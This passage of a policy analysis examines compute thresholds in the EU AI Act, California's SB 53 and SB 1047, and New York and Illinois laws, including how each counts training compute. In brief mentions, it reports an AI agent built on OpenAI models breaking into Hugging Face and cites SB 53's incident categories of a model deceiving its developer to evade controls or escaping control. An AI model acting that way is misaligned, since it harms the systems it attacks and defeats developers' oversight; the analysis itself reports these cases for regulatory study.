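- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it;
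- the number of registered end users.

The last two do not concern how a company trained its model. Since Article 51 covers equivalent capabilities "or an impact", the Commission could in principle designate a fairly ordinary model because a great many businesses depend on it.

Designation matters most for models that reach high capability with little training compute. One way to make such a model is distillation, or training it on the outputs of a stronger one. LexisNexis' legal news summary *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025) lists distillation, efficiency gains and reinforcement learning (training by reward for good answers) as developments that undermine the compute threshold. It also describes the Commission as under-resourced. This is a serious weakness because the Commission has to find models below the threshold and build the case for designation itself, whereas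 the presumption requires developers above it to come forward.

After the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the developer's duties begin when it is notified. The developer can request a reassessment after six months if it has detailed new reasons, and again six months after any refusal. Article 52 gives no matching right to developers whose models were classified through the compute presumption, even though the level of capability that counts as "most advanced" keeps rising.

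The Commission can also designate a model that crossed 10^25 if its developer failed to report it. The duties then apply retroactively from the day the model met the condition, and the developer risks a fine for not reporting it.

### What classification brings

All developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation, unless the model has systemic risk.

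Article 55 adds four duties for models in the category:

1. The developer evaluates the model using up-to-date methods, including adversarial (red-team) testing.
2. It assesses systemic risks and reduces them.
3. It keeps track of serious incidents and reports them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities.
4. It protects the model and the machines it runs on against cyberattack.

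The Commission expects risk assessment to continue throughout a model's life, with more thorough reviews before important decisions. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

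Most large developers intend to show compliance through a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is meant only for developers of models with systemic risk. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign the code at all. A company that does not sign must still meet every duty in Article 55 and find its own way to prove that it does.

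The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrections and restrict a model's availability in the EU. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The 7 percent maximum given in some news reports, including Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), is the highest in the Act and applies to other violations.

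### The power to change the number

Article 51 lets the Commission amend the threshold and add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act. A delegated act is legislation that the Commission adopts itself, under a power that Parliament and the Council of member states have given it.

Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months after the Commission notifies them of it, and either can extend that period by another three months. A new threshold would therefore take effect three to six months after notification, or sooner if both said early that they had no objection. The Commission's power to adopt these acts runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke it at any time.

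The Commission "shall" adopt such acts "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, which is stronger wording than a simple permission. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act) adds that the threshold "should be adjusted over time" and that thresholds should be strong predictors of capability and risk. If the 10^25 threshold no longer identifies the most advanced models, one can reasonably argue that the Commission has a duty to act, though "when necessary" gives it a lot of discretion.

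The Act mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold, but doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower it. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, because more companies can exceed 10^25 operations with models that are far from the best. The legal test compares models with the most advanced ones, so the text more easily supports raising the threshold.

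As far as the public record shows, the Commission has prepared to update the threshold but has not yet done so. According to MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, it intended to brief member states in September 2025 on plans for an update. In October the Joint Research Centre published the study by Erben and colleagues, who recommended regular review periods and continuing assessment by regulators and experts. Lennart Heim, who had argued for compute thresholds with Koessler the year before, was one of its four authors. The study does not represent the Commission's official position.

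In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities for secondary legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises MLex's reporting on the note, says that the Commission had moved the criteria for systemic risk down the list. This is a little odd. A better threshold would help, but the Commission needs the criteria to catch capable models that fall below any threshold.

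By April the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and member states had urged it to. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the following months and described the threshold as based on technology from two and a half years earlier. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act since.

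The legislature did not change the number when it adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, the first substantial amendment of the Act, in July 2026. The Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, until December 2027 and August 2028. It left Articles 51, 52 and 55 and Annex XIII unchanged, and the official text that took effect on 27 July still has 10^25.

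Two of the Omnibus's changes concern rules related to the threshold, but neither affects which models have systemic risk. The Omnibus restates the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts, adding new subjects and keeping the old ones, including the compute threshold. It also removes the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a formal measure for applying EU law, though the Commission must still publish its view of whether a code is adequate.

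### Enforcement so far

The Commission gained its powers while the Trump administration was attacking the EU's digital rules after a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law. News reports in July described an AI agent, powered by two OpenAI models, that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers confidently. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". A Commission official promised a "constructive dialogue" with developers.

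The AI Office, which does this work, had only 36 staff in its evaluation unit at the end of July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Omnibus now requires the EU to give the office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget process.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release, and a second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

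Only the safety set is closely related to the 10^25 threshold. The duty to publish a training summary applies to every general-purpose model, so we can't infer from those 30 companies how many models have systemic risk. The Commission has not named the recipients of either set. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, has reportedly confirmed that the safety questions went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

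By October the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report, says that Chinese companies were among those that received requests, and notes that a request doesn't establish a violation. It says the 30 or more replies were about safety and security, which doesn't match Mondaq's more detailed and probably more reliable account. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. No fine against a model developer under these rules appears to be public.

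No notification, rebuttal, decision on a rebuttal or designation under Article 52 appears to be public. There may still have been some, because developers send notifications to the Commission, and Article 52 doesn't require the Commission to publish them or its answers. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the Commission accepts rebuttals, or how rebuttable the presumption is in practice.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish only an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published one, so anyone who wants to know which models the presumption covers has to estimate their training compute from outside.

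## California's definition of a frontier model and its use in other states

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, uses its threshold of 10^26 operations only to determine which companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risk. Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, used the same threshold in a 2024 bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed partly because it singled out models by size and cost.

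### Who counts as a frontier developer

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. The number 10^26 appears nowhere else in the text. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to, so a company can become one months before it has a working model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

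Most of the requirements in California's law apply only to companies that cross both the compute and revenue thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Meta's revenue is far above $500 million, but training Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, would not have made Meta a frontier developer. A start-up with revenue of $300 million and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer, but not a large one.

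Unlike the EU AI Act, SB 53 doesn't require a developer to report its training compute or to tell the state that it has crossed the threshold. Each developer works out for itself whether the law covers it. If a company decided it was below 10^26 operations and published nothing, the Attorney General would have to show how much compute the model took.

### What each group must do

| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
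|---|---|---|
| **Safety framework** | No duty | Write, publish and comply with one; review it yearly; publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
| **Transparency report at release** | Website, contact channel, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps under the framework |
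| **Critical safety incidents** | Report to the state within 15 days; within 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same duty |
| **Risk from internal use** | No duty | Confidential summary to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| **False statements** | None that are materially misleading about catastrophic risk | None about compliance with the framework |
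| **Employees who raise concerns** | No retaliation against staff responsible for critical safety risks; notice of their rights | An anonymous internal reporting channel |
| **Civil penalty** | None in the law's penalty section | Up to $1 million per violation |

The basic transparency report contains little that a company wouldn't put on a product page anyway. A smaller frontier developer's more serious duty is to report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. But the penalty section names only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law without facing a civil penalty under it. (An employee whom it punished for speaking up could still sue.)

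Large developers have to do much more, mostly about catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

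The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does in response, how it protects the model weights from theft and how it uses outside assessors, among other subjects. The state sets no standard for any of these, so each company chooses its own commitments, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it breaks them. This gives companies a reason to promise little. The law also makes it harder to drop a promise quietly, because a company must publish a justification for any material change to its framework.

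A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a large frontier developer's yearly revenue, while the EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of turnover. A company could be fined for several violations at once, but the law probably relies more on publicity than on fines.

The compute threshold also affects which accidents a company has to report, because a critical safety incident must involve a frontier model. Four kinds of event qualify:

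- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wanted a tougher law after its models broke into Hugging Face. In November 2026, a state expert panel recommended shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

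### SB 1047 and the veto

Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill also covered companies that modified such a model if their fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. It defined a large computing cluster by the same speeds as Biden's order, so Wiener very likely took those numbers from the order.

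The cost condition would have had no effect at first. At the $1.80 per chip-hour that Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of 10^26 operations costs nearly $150 million, so every model above the compute threshold would also have met the cost condition. Once the price of an hour of the same computation fell below about $1.25, a run just above 10^26 operations would have cost less than $100 million and would no longer have been covered. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years, that takes about one year. After that, only the cost condition would have determined which ordinary training runs were covered, and it would have exempted larger and larger models as chips got cheaper.

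SB 1047's duties were much heavier than SB 53's. Before training, a developer would have had to build in the ability to shut a model down, write a detailed safety protocol and protect the model against sophisticated attackers. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. It would have needed an independent audit every year from 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its September analysis of SB 53, gives the penalties for a model that caused harm as up to 10 percent of the cost of the compute used to train it, and 30 percent for repeat offences. For any covered model, 10 percent would have been more than $10 million. (The same analysis wrongly describes 10^26 as operations per second. The bill's text is about the total.)

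Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, which the committee quotes at length, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted any rule to be based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading, and to keep pace with the technology.

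The first argument is strongest against the $100 million threshold. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set a new compute threshold from 2027, but the agency couldn't have changed the cost threshold, which would only have risen with inflation. A dangerous model that cost $20 million to train would have stayed outside the law however low the agency set the compute threshold.

His point about use is weaker for the harms that SB 1047 addressed. The setting in which a model is used matters a great deal for harms such as bad medical decisions or discrimination against job applicants, but much less for help with making a pathogen, because a person can ask any general chatbot for that help, including one that a company sells for writing emails.

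Newsom said in the same message that he agreed California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols and that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold. His complaint about smaller models also applies to SB 53, and its revenue threshold leaves out even more developers. But the two bills impose different duties, and a rule that makes companies publish documents does less damage when it covers the wrong models than a rule that can stop a release.

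### The expert report of June 2025

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to lead a group that would work out how California should regulate frontier AI. According to an analysis in Lawfare, this process built the consensus behind SB 53.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any bill in the group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and argued that lawmakers should decide what a policy is for before choosing a threshold. A threshold for publishing information might reasonably differ from one for outside testing. They also wanted lawmakers to be able to revise thresholds, both by changing the 10^26 figure and by replacing compute with a different measure.

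The Assembly committee quotes the report's more detailed section on scope, which explains that thresholds differ in how early a developer can know whether it has crossed them, how easy they are to measure and whether outsiders can check them. No single measure does well on all three, so the report rejects relying on one. It cites the EU's mix of a default compute threshold and other criteria as an example of a combined approach.

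The report was more critical of thresholds based on the company, such as its revenue. It considered them generally undesirable because small companies, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models. A revenue test might also cover huge firms in other industries that are only trying out AI.

The group used "frontier model" to mean the most capable models, a broader idea than the definition in SB 53, which covers only those trained with the most compute. Its examples from March 2025 include Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, a model that size would need about 520 trillion training tokens to reach the 10^26 threshold, more than 30 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, so QwQ-32B is almost certainly far below it.

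### What changed during 2025

SB 53 began in January 2025 as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was adding publication duties based on the expert report. In a statement in a California Legislature analysis, he said he chose 10^26 because companies training above that threshold were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on their most advanced models.

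The July column below follows the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), with the amendments it proposed on 16 July. The maximum penalty comes from its September analysis.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute line** | Models above 10^26, with a separate test for fine-tuning | Companies that have trained at least one model above 10^26 | Models above 10^26 |
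| **Money line** | Training cost above $100 million | Yearly revenue above $100 million | Yearly revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties only |
| **Who can update the definition** | A state agency could change the compute number from 2027 | The Attorney General, by regulation from 2027 | Only the Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| **Independent audits** | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
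| **Maximum penalty** | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

The change to the compute threshold removed many models from the law. Under the July version of the bill, once a company had trained one model with more than 10^26 operations, the duties covered all its foundation models, though it could explain in its safety protocol why it was leaving some out. In the final version, a model must itself exceed 10^26 operations to be covered. A large developer that releases a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations owes no transparency report on it, however capable the model is.

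The law's employee protections kept the wider scope and refer to foundation models in general, so a safety researcher at a frontier developer has legal protection when reporting a catastrophic danger from one of the company's smaller models. This may be deliberate, or the drafters may just not have changed that part.

The committee added the $100 million revenue line in July to avoid burdening small start-ups. But training at 10^26 operations costs about $150 million at the prices used above. A company with revenue of $500 million would spend about 30 percent of a year's revenue on one such run, and companies with less revenue would need substantial outside funding. So at those prices the revenue line exempts few small companies. It mostly exempts well-funded companies that don't sell much yet from all but the basic duties. This is odd because the law calls for a definition of a large frontier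 developer that covers "well-resourced" developers. The line will make more sense as computing gets cheaper and companies with modest budgets start to pass 10^26.

Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, also objected to the revenue threshold. They told the committee that SB 53 should focus on a model's risk, not its developer's size, and quoted the expert report's warning about company-level thresholds and its DeepSeek example. Following this argument would have extended the full duties to more companies.

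A revenue threshold alone could cover large companies that are only experimenting with AI and miss small companies with dangerous models. SB 53 avoids the first problem because a company, even a bank with billions in revenue, doesn't become a frontier developer unless it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. The law still leaves a gap for small companies with dangerous models. DeepSeek is a poor example of that gap, because outside estimates put the training compute of the models that made it famous well below 10^26 operations. On those estimates, the compute threshold would exclude these models even if the revenue threshold were removed.

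Anthropic took the opposite view in its letter of support. It thought smaller companies were less likely to build powerful models and shouldn't bear the cost of rules written for large ones. It also thought the law would keep competitors from cutting back on safety disclosures to get ahead.

According to the committee, these changes and others, including the end of the audits, responded to opponents' concerns.

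### The yearly review

Moving the power to update the definitions departs further from the expert report than any other change. The July version would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a large developer by regulation, without a new law. He could have raised the threshold or replaced compute with another measure, but he couldn't have brought in the small, dangerous developers that Newsom had worried about. If he found that smaller developers, or ones well behind the frontier, were creating catastrophic risk, he could only have proposed a response to the Legislature.

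Under the final law, the Department of Technology must advise the Legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department can only recommend changes, which the Legislature must then enact by statute, whereas the European Commission can change its compute threshold itself unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

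The department must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and align with a federal definition where that fits the law's purpose. It must also weigh public input, how far in advance developers can tell whether the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

Compute does well on most of these criteria, though outsiders often can't check how much was used. A test of dangerous capabilities does worse because nobody can run it before training. The federal government's classified cyber test does worse still, because a developer couldn't predict the result and the public couldn't verify it. The criteria therefore favour keeping some form of compute threshold, perhaps with other measures added.

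It is less clear whether the threshold should rise or fall. The law directs the department to keep the definition on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which suggests raising 10^26 as training runs grow. But the committee wanted a review because it expected more efficient training to reduce the compute needed for a model that could cause a catastrophe, which suggests lowering the threshold. The Legislature noted in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this might need further legislation. The department could reasonably recommend a higher threshold for frontier models and tell the Legislature that smaller models need a different approach.

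The California Department of Technology accepted public comments until 1 June 2026 through an online form with a section for each of the three definitions. The state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing in August 2026, and the department does not appear to have published its recommendations by late November.

### New York and Illinois

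New York and Illinois have since passed laws that, like SB 53, cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, says that SB 53 inspired both laws.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed combined 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million, as SB 1047 had. The amended act replaces the cost threshold with yearly revenue above $500 million, as in SB 53. Both states thus switched from model cost to company size, although the Californian experts had advised against company-level thresholds. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that New York's earlier version had no equivalent of California's yearly review.

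Illinois's SB 315 follows California's general approach but adds yearly independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, a lawyer's summary of the state laws. California had planned to require audits from 2030 but dropped them before its bill passed. A developer above the threshold in both states will therefore have to pay an outsider to check its compliance in Illinois, while California will mostly rely on what the developer publishes.

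CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that states still disagree on key definitions and scope, and that such details have often blocked legislation. California's review could widen the differences. The law requires the Department of Technology to consider federal and international thresholds but doesn't mention those of other states. If the Legislature changes its threshold in 2027 and other states don't change theirs, the same training run could make a company a frontier developer in New York but not in California, or the reverse.

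## How each rule counts the same training run

Two rules can set the same threshold, yet a model may exceed it under only one of them because the rules count different work toward the total. A developer usually starts with pre-training, the long first run on a large amount of general data. It then fine-tunes the model on smaller, selected sets of examples and trains it with reinforcement learning. Along the way, it may use a model to generate synthetic data (artificial training examples), combine the parameters of several models, and run unsuccessful experiments.

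### The Commission's annex

The AI Act bases its presumption on the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. A recital adds that this covers work meant to improve the model before release, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. In the annex to its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission made this a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes anything that directly adjusts the parameters, so reinforcement learning counts.

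The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer has a model write 100 examples and trains on the best 10, it must count the operations used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10. The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because developers may not be able to tell it from other public data. Read literally, the exception also lets a developer leave out the compute for data it generated and published itself, even though it knows where that data came from.

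When a developer combines the parameters of several models, or starts training from an existing model's parameters, it adds the compute that went into those models. Averaging two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 operations each gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold even though neither model was. The annex has no rule for counting compute that the models share. If both were fine-tuned from one base model of 8 × 10^24 operations, with 5 × 10^23 operations of fine-tuning each, the total is 9 × 10^24 if the base is counted once and 1.7 × 10^25 if it is counted twice. Counting it once makes more sense, since the developer used that compute only once.

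The Commission lets developers leave out:

- evaluations, red-team tests and other diagnostic work;
- exploratory research, and failed attempts at making synthetic data, if they help the model only through what people learn from them;
- the training of a parent model whose outputs the developer uses for distillation;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning;
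- calculations that chips repeat only to save memory.

The annex doesn't mention large training runs that developers abandon. The research exclusion probably covers such a run, as long as the developer doesn't reuse its parameters.

Distillation and the reuse of parameters can lead to very different totals for similar models. Suppose a company wants a small version of a model that took 10^26 operations to train. It could distill the large model, training a new small model on its answers, and leave the 10^26 out of the total. Or it could prune the large model, cutting away most of its parameters and training what remains. The 10^26 then seems to count, because the pruned model starts from existing parameters. If each method took a further 5 × 10^24 operations, the company would report 5 × 10^24 for the distilled model and 1.05 × 10^26 for the pruned one.

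The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after pre-training begins as work on the same model, even after release. A company that trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and then improves it using another 5 × 10^23 every few months would cross the threshold with its third update. It is less clear how to count two products built on the same base model. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^24 operations to train a base model, then 1.5 × 10^24 on a coding version and the same on a medical version. Each version took 9.5 × 10^24 operations in total, but the base and both versions together took 1.1 × 10^25. The guidelines describe all such work as part of one model's lifecycle, which suggests the larger figure, but the general rule counts only compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, which suggests the smaller one.

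Under the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, developers count only the compute that directly adjusts parameters. A model can therefore have two correct totals, one that includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data and one that excludes it.

### The Californian and American texts

SB 53 has one sentence on counting. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the text, the compute total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The statute doesn't mention synthetic data, merging, distillation or failed experiments. The word "include" could cover them, but a developer could reasonably argue that generating synthetic data isn't part of training.

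Reinforcement learning makes that distinction hard to defend. In reinforcement learning, a model typically writes many answers, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A developer making synthetic data may also have a model write many answers, then train on the best ones. The two processes can involve much the same computation, but SB 53 names only reinforcement learning.

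Executive Order 14110 is even less detailed. Its Federal Register text refers to "integer or floating-point operations" but doesn't specify which stages of development to count. It defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving floating-point numbers. An assignment stores a value, so on a literal reading the usual step of multiplying two numbers, adding a third and storing the result would count as three operations.

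A Federal Register note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal counts a combined multiplication and addition as two operations, the usual convention in the industry. Without the note, a company might have counted the pair as one and reported 7.5 × 10^25 operations for a model that took 1.5 × 10^26 to train. SB 53 doesn't define an operation.

The bureau's proposal also defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", which covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Generating synthetic data doesn't fit that definition well, because the model generating the data isn't learning from it. Since the trigger was a training run, a company that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations on one and discarded the result would still have had to report the run.

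| Work | EU guidelines | SB 53 | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed American rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pre-training** | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| **Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer** | Counts | Counts | Not mentioned | Counts as training, but possibly as a separate run |
| **Synthetic data** | Counts unless public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Probably doesn't count |
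| **Merged models** | Compute of all the models counts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Probably separate runs |
| **Parent model in distillation** | Doesn't count | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Probably a separate run |
| **Failed runs and experiments** | Don't count if only people learn from them | Not mentioned, but starting a run meant to pass 10^26 makes a company a frontier developer | Not mentioned, but companies had to report plans | A failed run above 10^26 counts |

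The European threshold refers only to floating-point operations, while the American and Californian ones also include integer operations. This makes little difference as long as most training uses floating-point numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally regardless of precision, so a developer that switches to a less precise number format will reach the threshold sooner on the same machines, because chips can process that format faster.

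### Modifying someone else's model

Under the annex alone, anyone who fine-tuned a large open model would have to count the original training run, so a small company could end up with a systemic-risk model after a few hours of fine-tuning. The Commission avoids this with a separate rule, under which a company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

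The test is a ratio because training on a given amount of data takes more operations in a model with more parameters. A fixed threshold would cover minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones.

If the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, a company that passes the one-third mark need only document its modification, cover the new data in its copyright policy and publish a summary of that data. If the original has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model does too, and the company must notify the Commission and meet all the safety duties in Article 55. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are likely to reach a third at present, and its *General FAQ* describes this as happening only in exceptional circumstances.

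A company that modifies a model may not know how much compute the original took. If it can't be expected to know and can't estimate the figure, it uses a third of the legal threshold in place of a third of the original's compute. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. For a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, the substitute is always lower than a third of the real figure, so a company modifying that model faces a lower cutoff when the original developer keeps its compute secret.

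The substitute thresholds are easy to mistake for the main rule. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, an unofficial summary, lists them, a third of 10^23 and a third of 10^25, directly under the one-third rule, as if they always applied.

The guidelines also don't explain whether a company should add up several modifications. Four rounds of 4 × 10^24 operations each, on a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25, total 1.6 × 10^25. That is more than a third of the original compute, although each round is only about a tenth. It can be unclear who is modifying the model, as when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's online service, choosing the data while the developer keeps the weights. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor here.

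SB 53 has no rule of this kind, although the vetoed SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning.

### Five invented models

The cases below apply the rules to invented American companies that sell their models in Europe. They treat the two American texts as if they were in force.

1. A company spends 7 × 10^25 operations on pre-training, 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 on generating synthetic data that it keeps private.
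2. A start-up spends 4 × 10^24 modifying an open model that took 3.8 × 10^25, the same as Llama 3.1 405B.
3. A company trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations. An unrelated company then modifies it with 2 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^26.
4. A company spends 5 × 10^24 training a small model on the answers of a model that took more than 10^26.
5. A company spends 6 × 10^23 training a model on DNA and protein sequences, and the model can produce only such sequences.

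| Case | EU AI Act (10^25) | SB 53 (10^26) | Executive Order 14110 (10^26) | Proposed American rule (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Synthetic data** | Over, at 1.1 × 10^26 | **Unclear:** 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 | **Unclear:** 7 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 | Probably under |
| **2. Start-up's modification** | Original is over; start-up has no developer's duties if it can find or estimate the original's compute | Under | Under | Under |
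| **3. Small modification by a second company** | Original is over; second company has no developer's duties | Model is over, but **unclear** whether either company is a frontier developer | **Unclear** | Under |
| **4. Distilled model** | Under, unless generating the answers took more than 5 × 10^24 | Probably under | Probably under | Under |
| **5. Biology model** | Probably not a general-purpose model | Under | Over the biological threshold of 10^23 | Left to a separate survey |

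**Synthetic data.** The European result is the same whether or not synthetic data counts, because pre-training alone is seven times the threshold. Under SB 53, pre-training and reinforcement learning add up to 9 × 10^25, so the company is a frontier developer only if synthetic data counts. The company would probably do best to comply, since a transparency report costs very little compared with the training. The proposed American rule would most likely not have covered the company, because even all its training added together would have been 9 × 10^25.

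The start-up's modification took 4 × 10^24 operations, well below the threshold of one third of the original model's 3.8 × 10^25, which is about 1.3 × 10^25. But if the start-up could not find or estimate the original's compute, it would have to use the substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^24, which its modification exceeds. It would then have to meet every duty for models with systemic risk for the same work. This should seldom happen with an open model, because anyone who downloads one can see how many parameters it has and needs only a reasonable guess at the number of training tokens to estimate the compute.

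**The small modification.** Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer only if it "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold. The original company used 9.9 × 10^25 operations and the second company used 2 × 10^24, which reach the threshold only when added together. Read literally, the law treats the result as a frontier model but neither company as a frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a transparency report. On another reading, the second company's total includes the original training run, because the counting sentence includes that run without specifying who carried it out. The second company would then be responsible for the model after doing 2 percent of the computing.

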